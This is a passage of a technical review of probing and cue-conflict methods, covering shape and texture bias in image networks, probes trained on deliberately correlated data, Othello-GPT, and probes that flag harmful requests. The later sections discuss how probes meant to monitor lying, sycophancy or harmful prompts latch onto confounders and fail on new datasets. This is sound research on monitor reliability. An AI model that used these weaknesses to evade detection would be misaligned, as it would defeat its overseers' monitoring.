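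*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested for this leakage by comparing networks' accuracy across categories. Networks tended to do best on the textures of the same categories whose silhouettes or edge drawings they recognised best, which there would be no particular reason to expect if the texture cues contained no shape information. With just 16 categories, some of this correlation could arise because certain categories are easy in any form, but the examples of visible outlines in the texture cues support the leakage explanation. Accuracy on the shape cues mainly followed accuracy on edge drawings and had little to do with accuracy on silhouettes, so the shape cues captured outlines only partly.

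### Preference, reliance and what the ratio hides

Even clean conflict images would show only which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree. Burgert and colleagues call this preference and distinguish it from reliance, which is how much accuracy a network loses when a cue is missing. A network might follow texture in every conflict and still recognise nearly all ordinary photographs with their texture removed, because shape would be enough when no texture contradicted it. Preference therefore helps predict a network's answers to conflict inputs but is a poor guide to how it would perform without one of the cues.

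Another problem with the shape bias is that it is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how many images a network recognises. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises hardly anything, naming the shape of 8% of images and the texture of 2%. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as that of a network that names the shape of 80% of images and the texture of 20%.

A network's shape bias, the percentage of its shape and texture answers that are shape answers, can rise even when the network names few additional shapes. Hermann and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one that had first learned to tell how far an image had been rotated. The second network's shape bias was 32.3%, against 21.9% for the ordinary one, but the share of conflict images whose shape it named was only slightly higher, at 14.2% against 13.5%. Nearly all of the change came from texture answers, which fell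 from 48.2% to 29.8%. In their experiment with altered crops and colours, by contrast, shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3%. Reporting both shape and texture answers, as Hermann and colleagues do, is enough to tell the two cases apart.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance on each cue by damaging one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and recording how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. Cutting a photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts the object's global shape, meaning its overall arrangement. A 6 by 6 grid also breaks up its local shape, meaning its parts and their contours. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, this time choosing from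 category names instead of silhouettes.

The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network, and CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with captions.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
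| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on images with little texture but only 28% on images without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. With modern training, ResNet-50 kept more than twice as much of its accuracy without local shape, so its reliance on local shape doesn't come from the architecture alone. This reliance also varies with the subject of the images. When the researchers trained ResNet-50 on aerial and satellite images, smoothing the texture substantially reduced its accuracy, presumably because fields and residential areas look more like patterns than like objects with an outline.

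Part of the disagreement with the 2018 study is about terminology. Shuffling an image on a 6 by 6 grid cuts it into pieces about 37 pixels wide. This breaks up some contours that Geirhos and colleagues would count as texture, such as the outlines in a picture of many bottles. Burgert and colleagues themselves suggest that the 2018 result may have reflected reliance on local shape. If so, both studies could be describing the same behaviour under different names.

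Suppression can also distort the results, because the two kinds of damage may not be equally severe. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the fine texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the edge structure. A network that relied equally on both cues could easily lose more accuracy from the shuffle.

Shuffling also adds straight lines where the pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these lines by drawing them over unshuffled photographs. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% with the lines alone and 7% with the full shuffle. The researchers correctly conclude that the lines can't explain the whole effect, but the lines alone seem to produce nearly half of the loss. The lines also interrupt some real contours, so this control is imperfect. ConvNeXtV2 still scored 91% with the lines and 35% with the shuffle,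 so most of its loss comes from moving the pieces. Modern training methods complicate the comparison further, because some black out or mix parts of images and may have prepared the newer networks for this kind of damage.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two kinds of damage on one scale. They computed simple statistics of each photograph with a fixed formula and found the combinations of these statistics that best separate the 16 categories in undamaged photographs. They then measured separability, J, as the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within categories. The damage done by a transformation is

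SDI = 1 − J_damaged / J_clean,

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If blurring reduces J from 2 to 1.5, for instance, its SDI is 0.25.

Jiang and colleagues compared blurring, which removes texture, with warping, which bends shapes. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blurring than under warping. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

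The reversal doesn't show that unequal damage was the only problem, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping. A warped cat still has unbroken contours and ears on its head, so warping may preserve the local shape that shuffling destroys. Their scale also depends on simple image statistics. A blur could remove details that a network needs while barely changing these statistics, and the network would then appear to rely on texture more than it does. Jiang and colleagues rightly point out, though, that moving a whole picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowers the measures of edge structure without changing anything that matters for recognition. The 18% figure for shuffling may therefore exaggerate the damage. Whether ImageNet networks rely more on shape or on texture remains unsettled, and the answer may well depend on how a cue is removed.

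### Outlines and shuffled patches

Kim and colleagues went back to images that contain only one cue, the kind that networks had handled badly in 2018. Their dataset, REFINED-BIAS, has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses and clocks, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs. Each category has 300 images, for a total of 6,000.

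To make a shape image, a program separates the object from its background, blurs the inside of the object to remove texture, and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, the program cuts patches of several sizes from inside the object, avoiding its outline, and rearranges them. People checked the images and discarded bad ones, but repeating the main experiments without this check led to the same conclusions.

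These images are easier to recognise than the older conflict images. Kim and colleagues measured agreement between raters using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture with the new images, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 with the older ones. Raters named the texture correctly in 87% of the new images but only 42% of the older ones. The task was harder with the older images because raters had to name both cues in each picture, but people should be able to do this if both cues are usable. If people often can't make out the texture, a human shape bias of 95.9% partly reflects the quality of the pictures.

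Kim and colleagues also object that the older test considers only the 16 categories. If a network's first answer is "rabbit", which is not among them, and its second is "cat", the test counts the answer as "cat". With all 1,000 ImageNet labels allowed, convolutional networks on average named the shape in only 4% of the older conflict images and the texture in 21%, so most of their answers matched neither cue. On the new images they named 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. The restriction has less effect on shape bias, at least for ResNet-50, which scores 22% on the older images with the restricted labels and 19% with all of them.

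Kim and colleagues use the mean reciprocal rank instead of accuracy because a network can come close to the right answer without ranking it first. An image scores 1 if the correct label is the network's first choice, 1/2 if it is the second and 1/100 if it is the hundredth. For three images with these ranks, the average is about 0.50, whereas accuracy would be 0.33. The average over the shape images is the network's shape sensitivity, and the average over the texture images is its texture sensitivity. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two, which can still be examined separately.

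An ordinary ResNet-50 was almost equally sensitive to shape (0.563) and texture (0.568). The separate values are most useful for networks with adversarial training, which trains a network to withstand small changes designed to fool it. On the older images, the ResNet-50 trained against the largest changes of one type had a shape bias of 74%, up from 22% without such training. On the new images, its sensitivities to shape (0.43) and texture (0.50) were both lower than the ordinary network's, so it had not become better at recognising shapes, at least when they were white outlines on black.

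Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the older test is wrong about adversarial training. That doesn't quite follow, because a network can become worse at recognising isolated outlines and still classify by shape more often when an image contains both cues. REFINED-BIAS measures how well a network can do with each cue alone. None of its images contain competing cues, so it can't show which cue a network would use when they conflict. Kim and colleagues say that the dataset still measures preference, but this seems to me a different quantity from preference in a conflict.

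Their validation of the dataset is also open to question. They sorted training methods by whether each should encourage the use of shape, and all four groups that should do so showed a higher shape preference on the new images. This result gives the dataset some support, but the expectations could be wrong. The scores also depend on the choice of categories. The shape score comes from objects like hourglasses and the texture score from objects like strawberries, so a network that is good at recognizing hourglasses will seem to prefer shape. When Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with less distinctive categories, none of the four groups differed significantly from the ordinary network.

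### Conflict images for cues nobody has named

All of these tests start from two cues that the researchers had already identified. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, find conflict inputs without naming any cue. They take two networks that agree on nearly all ordinary images and search for an image on which the networks disagree, so at least one network must be wrong about it.

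Suppose network A should recognise a handwritten 7 in the image and network B a 3. The search maximises the smallest of four numbers:

min { p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

Here p_A(7) is the probability, according to A, that the image contains a 7, and the other terms are defined in the same way. If A gives 0.9 for a 7 and 0.05 for a 3, while B gives 0.8 for a 3 and 0.1 for a 7, the four terms are 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, and the score is 0.8. The search starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the score. Golan and colleagues accepted images that scored at least 0.75.

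They did this for every pair among nine networks trained on handwritten digits. Thirty people then rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary ones. Many images made from pairs of standard classifiers didn't look like any digit, so both networks were responding to something that people don't use. The network whose answers best matched the ratings had learned what images of each digit look like, not just how to tell the digits apart. On the ordinary digits alone, however, the standard classifiers matched people better. In a second experiment, with seven networks trained on small colour photographs, the best network overall was again not the best on ordinary images. A ranking based on controversial images therefore may not hold for the inputs a network normally receives.

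The same idea could help with probes. For example, a search for biographies on which two of the surgeon and nurse readouts disagree might have revealed their unequal responses to gender, even if no one had suspected them. Changing pixels gradually has no direct equivalent for words, but Golan and colleagues note that researchers can also search a large existing collection for controversial inputs. Someone would still have to work out what the results have in common, which may be impossible if they look like noise. The search also can't reveal a confounder that both probes follow in the same way, because they won't disagree about it.

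### From a network's answers to its features

Apart from the probes that Hermann and colleagues trained, these experiments measure a network's final answers, not what any single feature or probe tracks. The decoding results suggest that a network can contain features that track shape even when it answers by texture. Features that track a texture such as fur can also exist in a network with a high shape bias.

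To test a probe for cats, researchers could show the network conflict images and record the probe's score instead of the network's answer. The full image set should cover all four combinations of shape (cat or not) and texture (cat or not). Images whose shape and texture agree should go through style transfer too, for example by putting one cat's fur on another cat's shape. Otherwise only the conflict images would be processed, and the probe might respond to the processing. The background would still be textured, so it would make sense to repeat the test with the background masked.

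The probe's training images also matter. Hermann and colleagues trained their probes on conflict images, which is a good way to test whether the activations contain information about shape. To find out what a cat probe normally tracks, researchers would have to train it on ordinary photographs and use the conflict images only for testing.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for separate representations of content and style inside image networks. Content covers what a picture shows, including shape and layout, and style covers texture, colours and artistic rendering. They learned a linear transformation that splits the activations into a content part, a style part and a remainder. They trained it on pairs of images that show either the same scene in two styles or two scenes in the same style. In the test set, every image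 shared its scene with 99 others and its style with another 99. They then checked whether an image's nearest neighbours in the content part showed the same scene, and whether those in the style part shared its style.

Saha and colleagues report that content and style separate in this way even though the same neurons take part in both. Testing one neuron at a time could therefore find only mixtures of the two, while testing directions that combine many neurons separates them. The transformation was trained on examples of this distinction, so the result shows that content and style are separable in the activations. Finding the right neighbours doesn't show that the network uses either one when it classifies an image.

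To test what one part of a network contributes, researchers would have to remove it and see which answers change. Saha and colleagues did this in small recurrent networks trained on several tasks. In one type of network, removing the neurons most specific to a task impaired performance on the other task so much that their index of selective damage was 0. Removing learned directions instead raised the index to 0.47.

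## Training data with a known correlation built in

Conflict images show which cue a trained network follows, but nobody knows exactly how closely shape and texture were correlated in the photographs it learned from. Researchers can avoid this problem by building the training data themselves. They choose two variables, decide how often each one matches the label, train a classifier, and test it on combinations that were rare or missing in training. They can also vary the correlation to see when the classifier switches from one variable to the other.

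If researchers train a whole network on correlated data, the result shows which variable that kind of network tends to learn, but if they train only a probe on a frozen network, it shows which of the variables already in the activations the probe picks up.

### An easy variable and a hard one

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained small networks on 32-digit binary strings. The first 16 digits carried an easy variable, which a single linear layer can read. The last 16 carried a hard one, which requires an XOR and therefore more than one layer. The hard variable matched the label in 90% of the examples, while the easy variable's match rate (its predictivity) ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 100%. To measure how much a network relied on one variable, they tested the network on data in which the other no longer predicted the label.

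The networks relied on the hard variable when the easy one was a poor predictor, but they switched before the two were equally reliable. They already preferred the easy variable when it was 80% reliable. If the two variables err independently, they disagree on 26% of inputs, with the hard one right on 18% and the easy one on 8%, so an ideal classifier would follow the hard one whenever they disagree. The networks could learn the hard variable from the same number of examples (256), since they did so when the easy one was uninformative.

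Linear probes on the last hidden layer recovered the easy variable fairly accurately even when it had no predictive value. They recovered the hard variable reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. AlexNet, by contrast, kept much more information about shape than its outputs reflected. Whether an unused variable stays decodable seems to depend on the variable and the network.

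Hermann and Lampinen also made images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour was much easier to decode from the trained network. When shape and texture both did, shape was much easier to decode. Linear probes on a network with random weights also decoded colour best, then shape, then texture, so probing an untrained network can predict, with little compute, which variable will be easier to decode after training. In some layers, the variable that was harder to decode after training had been easier to decode before it, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

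"Easy" can mean several things, however. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated a variable's predictivity from its availability, meaning how readily a network can extract it. Their inputs were lists of 100 numbers of the form

x = k₁z₁w₁ + k₂z₂w₂,

where z₁ and z₂ are the values of the two variables, w₁ and w₂ are random directions, and k₁ and k₂ set how large each variable appears in the input. Raising k₁ makes the first variable more prominent but no more reliable. Even an ideal classifier makes some use of both variables when they are correlated, so they measured how far each network's reliance departed from the ideal.

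Networks could rely more on a variable that was 85% accurate than on one that was 90% accurate if the less accurate one was 64 times as large. Deeper networks showed more of this bias. Linear networks showed relatively little, but adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object even when its colour was the worse predictor. This is consistent with Wolff and Wolff's finding that the number of pixels in each cue matters.

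Linear probes have a similar weakness. A linear classifier can compensate for a small signal with a large weight, provided the training data contain conflict inputs from which it can learn the right weight. If two variables are perfectly correlated, nothing in the data favours a large weight on the smaller signal, and regularisation penalises large weights.

### Contests between 37 text variables

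The LessWrong post about Spanish code and English prose applies this design to ordinary text. It covers 37 yes-or-no variables, including language, code, hedging, emotional tone, lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and the presence of one planted word. These form 666 pairs, and the researchers could build a four-cell grid for 663 of them. For each grid, they trained on two diagonally opposite cells and tested on the other two, then swapped the training and test cells, for a total of 1,326 tests. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model.

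A language model wrote most of the passages, and a second model checked whether each one had the intended values of both variables. Both classes used the same pool of topics, so a classifier could not tell them apart by topic. A program made the mechanical changes, such as putting a passage in capitals or in leetspeak (digits in place of some letters). The researchers then trained two main kinds of classifier. One was the whole model, fine-tuned to output the correct label, X or Y, after each passage. The other was a probe trained only on the frozen model's activations, averaged over the passage.

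The results are in log-odds. If a classifier gives a label the probability p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), so 0 means 50% and 5 means about 99.3%. The difference between variables A and B is the average log-odds in favour of A's label over the two held-out cells. In one comparison, the training cells held emotional lies and unemotional truths. The classifier gave a true, emotional passage the emotional label with log-odds of 10.4. Another passage, unemotional and false in every sentence, blamed the tides on underground clockwork engines. The classifier gave it the unemotional label with log-odds of 5.6. For these two passages, the average difference in favour of tone over lying is 8.0.

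If s in the earlier score equation is the log-odds, the difference between language and code is exactly β − α. This shows how much more weight one variable has than the other, but not how large either weight is.

The researchers then looked for a single number for each variable, its strength S, such that

difference between A and B ≈ S_A − S_B.

These strengths are similar to Elo ratings in chess. To test them, the researchers predicted the winner of each pair using strengths fitted to all the other pairs. The predictions were right for 92.4% of pairs under fine-tuning and 96.5% under probing. Each variable in the held-out pair also appeared in dozens of other pairs, so this shows that the results follow a consistent ranking, but not that the ranking alone could predict the strength of a new variable.

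Language and leetspeak, which affect nearly every word, were among the strongest variables. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and references to being an AI were among the weakest. This is a problem for monitors of such behaviour, because a classifier trained to detect lying would instead learn almost any other variable that correlated with lying in its training data.

Making the weaker variable more obvious had little effect on the probes. For the 33 variables that allowed it, the researchers wrote more extreme passages, such as ones in which every sentence was a lie. This moved the probes by only 0.22 on average and changed the winner in one of 663 contests, but it moved fine-tuned models by 3.7 and changed the winner in 58% of near ties. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, the safety-related variables, especially harmfulness, were also stronger under fine-tuning, but the gains were generally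 smaller for probes.

### Why probes follow the larger shift

The probe results have a simple explanation. Suppose that switching a passage between prose and code moves its activation along a direction u, and switching between English and Spanish moves it along v. With a and b equal to ±1 as before, the activation is

h = m + au + bv,

where m is a constant. The average activation is m + u + v for Spanish code and m − u − v for English prose. A strongly regularised probe points roughly along the difference between these averages, which is the direction u + v. Its weights for the two variables are then

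α = u·u + u·v and β = v·v + u·v,

so β − α = |v|² − |u|². The overlap between the directions, u·v, drops out. If u has length 2 and v has length 3, language wins by 9 − 4 = 5 however much the directions overlap.

The measured probe strengths closely followed the size of these shifts in the averaged activations, even for unusual variables such as a planted random string. Which of two correlated variables a probe tracks therefore depends mostly on which one moves the averaged activations further, and is weak evidence of which one matters more to the model.

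The strengths measured with probes and with fine-tuning had a rank correlation of only 0.63 (1 would mean the same order). Planted words and phrases, for example, were stronger under fine-tuning than their small effect on the activations would suggest, so fine-tuning depends on more than the size of that effect. Researchers therefore can't reliably use a probe to predict what a fine-tuned classifier would learn from the same data.

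The two methods also responded differently when the prompt named the wanted variable, for instance by asking the model to classify texts by how many specific figures they contain. In most contests this moved the fine-tuned model towards the named variable, probably because the model could already follow the instruction to some extent, so fitting the labels that way took only a small change to its weights. The probe barely moved. The instruction came before the passage and could have changed the passage's activations, but it hardly did, so u and v stayed as they were. Averaging over the passage also gives little weight to the position where the model is about to answer, so a probe there might respond more.

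If strength alone determined which variable wins, reversing the correlation would never change the winner. The algebra predicts this for probes, since the weights become u − v and the difference is again |v|² − |u|². Almost all the exceptions occurred under fine-tuning. A model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. Reversing the correlation between sycophancy and hedging also changed the winner. Such cases were more common when the two variables overlapped in the activations, but the researchers found no rule that predicted them. A fine-tuning experiment that tests only one direction of the correlation can therefore give a misleading answer.

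AI tools ran most of the study's experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, but is about 80% confident in the overall account. The greatest worry is the generated passages, which the author only spot-checked. The ranking for probes seems the safest result because it agrees with the algebra and was almost the same in four other models tested on 100 pairs (rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99). However, flawed passages could have affected all the models in the same way.

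### Correlations below 100%

A perfect correlation is the hardest case, and conflict inputs in the training data can break it. The LessWrong study added passages from the two missing cells, labelled according to the weaker variable. Their effect depended on the number of passages rather than their share of the data. This is encouraging for large natural datasets, where even 1% of the inputs can be a lot of passages. Filling one missing cell completely was enough for the probe to get the other right in 69% of the grids. This usually failed when the two variables' strengths differed by more than about 12.7, and most failures involved behaviours such as lying.

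*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that image networks learned a shortcut more easily as its correlation with the true label rose. *From Isolation to Entanglement* set correlations for sparse autoencoders to study steering. Klein set them for probes, making the confounder match the label in 50%, 70% or 90% of the training examples.

One of Klein's comparisons used two confounders in the same Amazon reviews. Words like "I" and "my" are about equally common in negative and positive reviews (66% and 68%), while words like "not" appear in 64% of negative reviews but only 30% of positive ones. When either confounder matched the label in 90% of training examples, the typical accurate probe relied more on first-person words than on negation. Adding or removing first-person words moved its sentiment score by 12% to 17% of the gap between negative and positive reviews, compared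 with 5% to 6% for negation words. The probes had therefore picked up the correlation from their training sample, and a variable's natural association with sentiment was a poor guide to the risk that a probe would rely on it.

With balanced training data, this effect mostly disappeared, except in restaurant reviews, where changing only the opinion of the food still shifted some of Qwen's best probes for service by as much as 28% of the gap. The algebra above suggests that this happens because a probe trained on balanced data points along u, the direction for service, but still responds to food with weight u·v. Klein found that the directions for food and service overlapped heavily, with cosines between 0.65 and 0.83 (1 would mean the same direction). Balancing the data removes the correlation between the variables but may leave this overlap in the model.

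Klein also tried choosing among probes by their AUROC on conflict inputs from a development set. For probes trained at 90% on the surgeon and nurse biographies, this lowered Qwen's average response to gender from 22% to 13% of the gap. Adding probes trained after removing the gender direction to the candidates lowered it to 3%. Both changes reduced the ordinary AUROC by 0.002 or less.

In the student workshop paper *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) asks whether the overlap between two such directions can predict when a shortcut will do harm. Singh fine-tuned two small models to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences. To create the shortcut, Singh put negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case in a chosen share of the training data. Without the shortcut, Llama 3.2 1B classified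 93.2% of ordinary sentences correctly, and Gemma 3 1B classified 91.8% correctly. With the shortcut in 99% of the training data, accuracy fell to 49.0% for Llama, about chance, and 60.2% for Gemma.

During training, Singh fitted one probe for sentiment and another for the shortcut, and computed the absolute cosine between their weights. A cosine of 0 means the directions are at right angles. When capitals were the shortcut, the cosine ended at 0.28 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma. In another version, the shortcut was a label, "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2", that predicted the sentiment. The cosine was then below 0.01 in both models, although probes could easily decode the labels. Singh concludes that a shortcut does harm when its direction aligns with the task's direction.

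The results only partly support this. Llama's accuracy was still 14.0 points higher with the speaker labels than without them, so a cosine near zero evidently doesn't make a shortcut harmless. The difference was similar (15.0 points) for a third shortcut, word overlap between two sentences in a test of logical inference, which had a cosine above 0.1.

Singh also trained the models with a penalty on the overlap. For capitals and word overlap, accuracy without the shortcut rose by exactly 10.0 points in all four combinations of model and task, for instance from 69.6% to 79.6% and from 80.2% to 90.2%. Such identical gains are unlikely to be a coincidence, and the graphs of repeated runs are titled "illustrative". Llama's accuracy on capitals before the penalty is 69.6% here but 49.0% in the earlier experiment, perhaps because this one used 10,000 training examples and the earlier one seems to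 have used 2,000. The benefit of the penalty needs independent replication.

### The order of events in a login protocol

Controlled data can also give evidence that a probe tracks the intended variable. In one experiment, researchers wrote about 4,000 artificial sessions on a login page and ran them through the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Three failed login attempts lock the account, and logging out resets the count. At each event the session is in one of six states: logged in, locked, in breach of a rule, or logged out with zero, one or two failures. The text never names the state, and the third failure produces the same error message as the first two.

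A linear probe read the correct state 88.6% of the time, but a classifier given only the text reached 76.9%, so much of the probe's success could have come from which events the text mentions. To separate the state from the events mentioned, the researchers looked at sets of events that lead to different states in different orders. For example, two failures followed by a login and a logout leave the count at zero, but the same events with the failures last leave it at two. A method that ignores order must give the same answer in both cases, so it does best by choosing the more common state for that set of events.

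On these sessions, a method that ignores the order of events can score at most 60.4%. The probe scored 80.8%, so the activations must carry information about that order. The same procedure scored much lower on a network with random weights.

This does not quite show that the model tracks the state, because a probe could also beat the limit by following something simpler that depends on order, such as the most recent login or logout. There is some evidence that this probe did. When the researchers compared only "two failures" and "locked", which differ only in the number of failures, the probe was right 50.8% of the time on the order-dependent sessions. It also recognised "two failures" 82% of the time immediately after a failed attempt but only 10% of the time after five to eight further uneventful turns, mostly because it read the state as "locked". The probe seems to have relied partly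 on elapsed turns instead of the number of failures.

The researchers conclude that the model doesn't store the count at all. To check this, they trained two probes on separate halves of the data and found that they agreed on only 34% of the original probe's errors. They argue that the probes would have agreed more often if the model had stored a wrong count. This argument is hard to reconcile with the steady drift towards "locked", which should lead both probes to make the same mistake. A linear probe could also miss a count that the model stores nonlinearly.

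### Black and white, or mine and yours

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without seeing a board. Nonlinear probes recovered the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations, but linear probes did poorly, which suggested that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

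Linear probes on a model trained to predict Othello moves never got beyond about 75% accuracy when they classified squares as black, white or empty. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the same discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes reached 99.6%.

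Black moves on odd turns and white on even turns, so a black disc is "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even turns. If the network has a direction for "mine", discs of either colour have a positive value along it half the time and a negative value the other half, and the two colours have the same average over a game. In the score equation, with a for black and b for an odd turn, α and β are zero and only the interaction γ remains. A linear probe therefore cannot read colour from this direction, but a nonlinear probe can, by combining "mine" with whose turn it is.

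To find out which of two correlated variables a probe tracks, researchers can train it on data where the variables always match and test it where they conflict. In Othello, black moves on odd turns, so "black" and "mine" are then the same label, and a probe trained only on those turns could track either. On even turns, the two labels conflict for every occupied square. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda reports that probes trained on only odd or only even turns were nearly perfect on those turns, and worked reasonably well on the other turns once their output was reversed. A probe for "black" would have needed no reversal, so these probes were tracking "mine".

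A probe might also track who placed each disc, which differs from its current owner only if the disc has been flipped. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers that were given who had played on each square and when, but did not compute flips. They predicted "mine", "theirs" or "empty" with 81% accuracy, against 99% for a linear probe on the network. The linear probe for black and white reached only 74%, below the 80% that classifiers with the same placement information reached for those labels. The probe for "mine" is therefore evidence that the network computes flips, but the probe for black and white is not.

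The network also uses this variable. When Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations towards "mine" or "yours" for one square, the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. The average number of errors, measured against the legal moves on that board, fell from 2.7 to 0.1. But late in a game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network may also be able to find legal moves without the whole board.

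Black and white had seemed the obvious way to describe the board, and Nanda would not have got the idea for the alternative from a perfectly controlled dataset. He thought of it only after noticing neurons that were active on every other move.

### What full control costs

Othello and the login page have exact rules, so researchers can calculate the true state of every input. Most text has no such rules, so researchers often ask a language model to write passages with the properties they want. The generated text may contain unintended cues to the label.

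Garg examined published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. The probes were trained on role-played conversations written to reveal these attributes. A classifier given only short strings of letters and words from the same conversations reached 92% to 98%. Its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% when it was trained on conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested on ones from Llama-2-Chat, so some of the cues seem to be specific to how one model writes such users. The probes' high accuracy can't show whether Llama-2-Chat represents the user's attributes, because the wording alone is enough to predict them.

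A four-cell grid removes part of this problem, because verbal habits that a generator shows in all four cells can't help a classifier tell the cells apart. Differences between the cells, such as in passage length, can still distort the result. The LessWrong study matched passage length in the test cells but not in the training cells. Repeating the experiment with passages from another generator, or from people, would help detect such effects.

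The choice of variables is also artificial. Klein's 90% correlation between first-person words and sentiment doesn't exist in ordinary Amazon reviews, so a probe trained on ordinary reviews might never confuse the two. Real data can contain several shortcuts at once. When the LessWrong study extended its design from two variables to six, the ranking only partly held. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* tested a network on bird pictures with two shortcuts. The network learned one shortcut faster than the true label and the other more slowly, and the study's measure of availability could not detect the slower one.

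A variable with a familiar name may not be the one that matters in practice. In the LessWrong study, "lying" means that a passage contains at least one clearly false claim, and the model only reads the passage. A deception monitor has to detect when the model itself is writing something it represents as false, and the activations may look quite different in that case. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests probes on that harder problem, which has its own confounders. The low rank of lying among the 37 variables is a reason for caution about such monitors, but it doesn't measure how strong a signal they would have.

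## Rewritten prompts: probes for harmful requests and for evaluations

Researchers can avoid some of the artificiality of generated text by starting from existing prompts. They can then test a probe on another dataset, which changes topic, phrasing, length and origin all at once, or rewrite the prompts so that one named property changes and the rest stay roughly the same. Testing on a new dataset shows whether the probe generalises, but if the probe fails to generalise, only a controlled rewrite can show which change was responsible.

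### Harmful requests from another dataset

A probe that flags harmful requests could warn developers before a language model answers them. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested such probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the last-layer activation at the last position of each prompt. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On new prompts from the same datasets, the probes were more than 98% accurate. On HarmBench, which contains only harmful requests, they flagged between 0% and 30.5% of the prompts.

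A threshold that is too high for the new dataset can't fully explain such low figures. It would make the probe flag fewer harmful requests, but the probe could still rank them above harmless ones. In six of the seven models, however, the probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of Dolly, another collection of harmless prompts, than of HarmBench. For Gemma-3-27B, it flagged 10.2% of Dolly and none of HarmBench.

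These probes may have learned to distinguish questions from commands. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, Dolly contains many questions, and HarmBench consists mostly of commands. But the datasets also differ in topic and length, and either difference could also explain the figures.

Training on more varied data makes the drop smaller but no easier to explain. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 17 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts, trained linear probes on all but one, and tested them on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when every dataset contributed to both training and testing, and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Across the four models tested, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of the prompts in AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench.

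Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe could get the label right just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations 89% of the time. Yet accuracy also dropped by 12.5 points on five datasets that mix the two classes. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by another 1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset of hidden malicious instructions and fell by 34.4 on another. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the drop.

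### Harmless content in the phrasing of a harmful request

Wang and colleagues suspected that their probes had learned the wording of the harmful datasets. They first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only the frequencies of words and short phrases. On new prompts from the training datasets, most classifiers were more than 95% accurate, and the worst reached 84%. The wording was therefore enough to predict the label, though the result doesn't prove that the probes relied on it.

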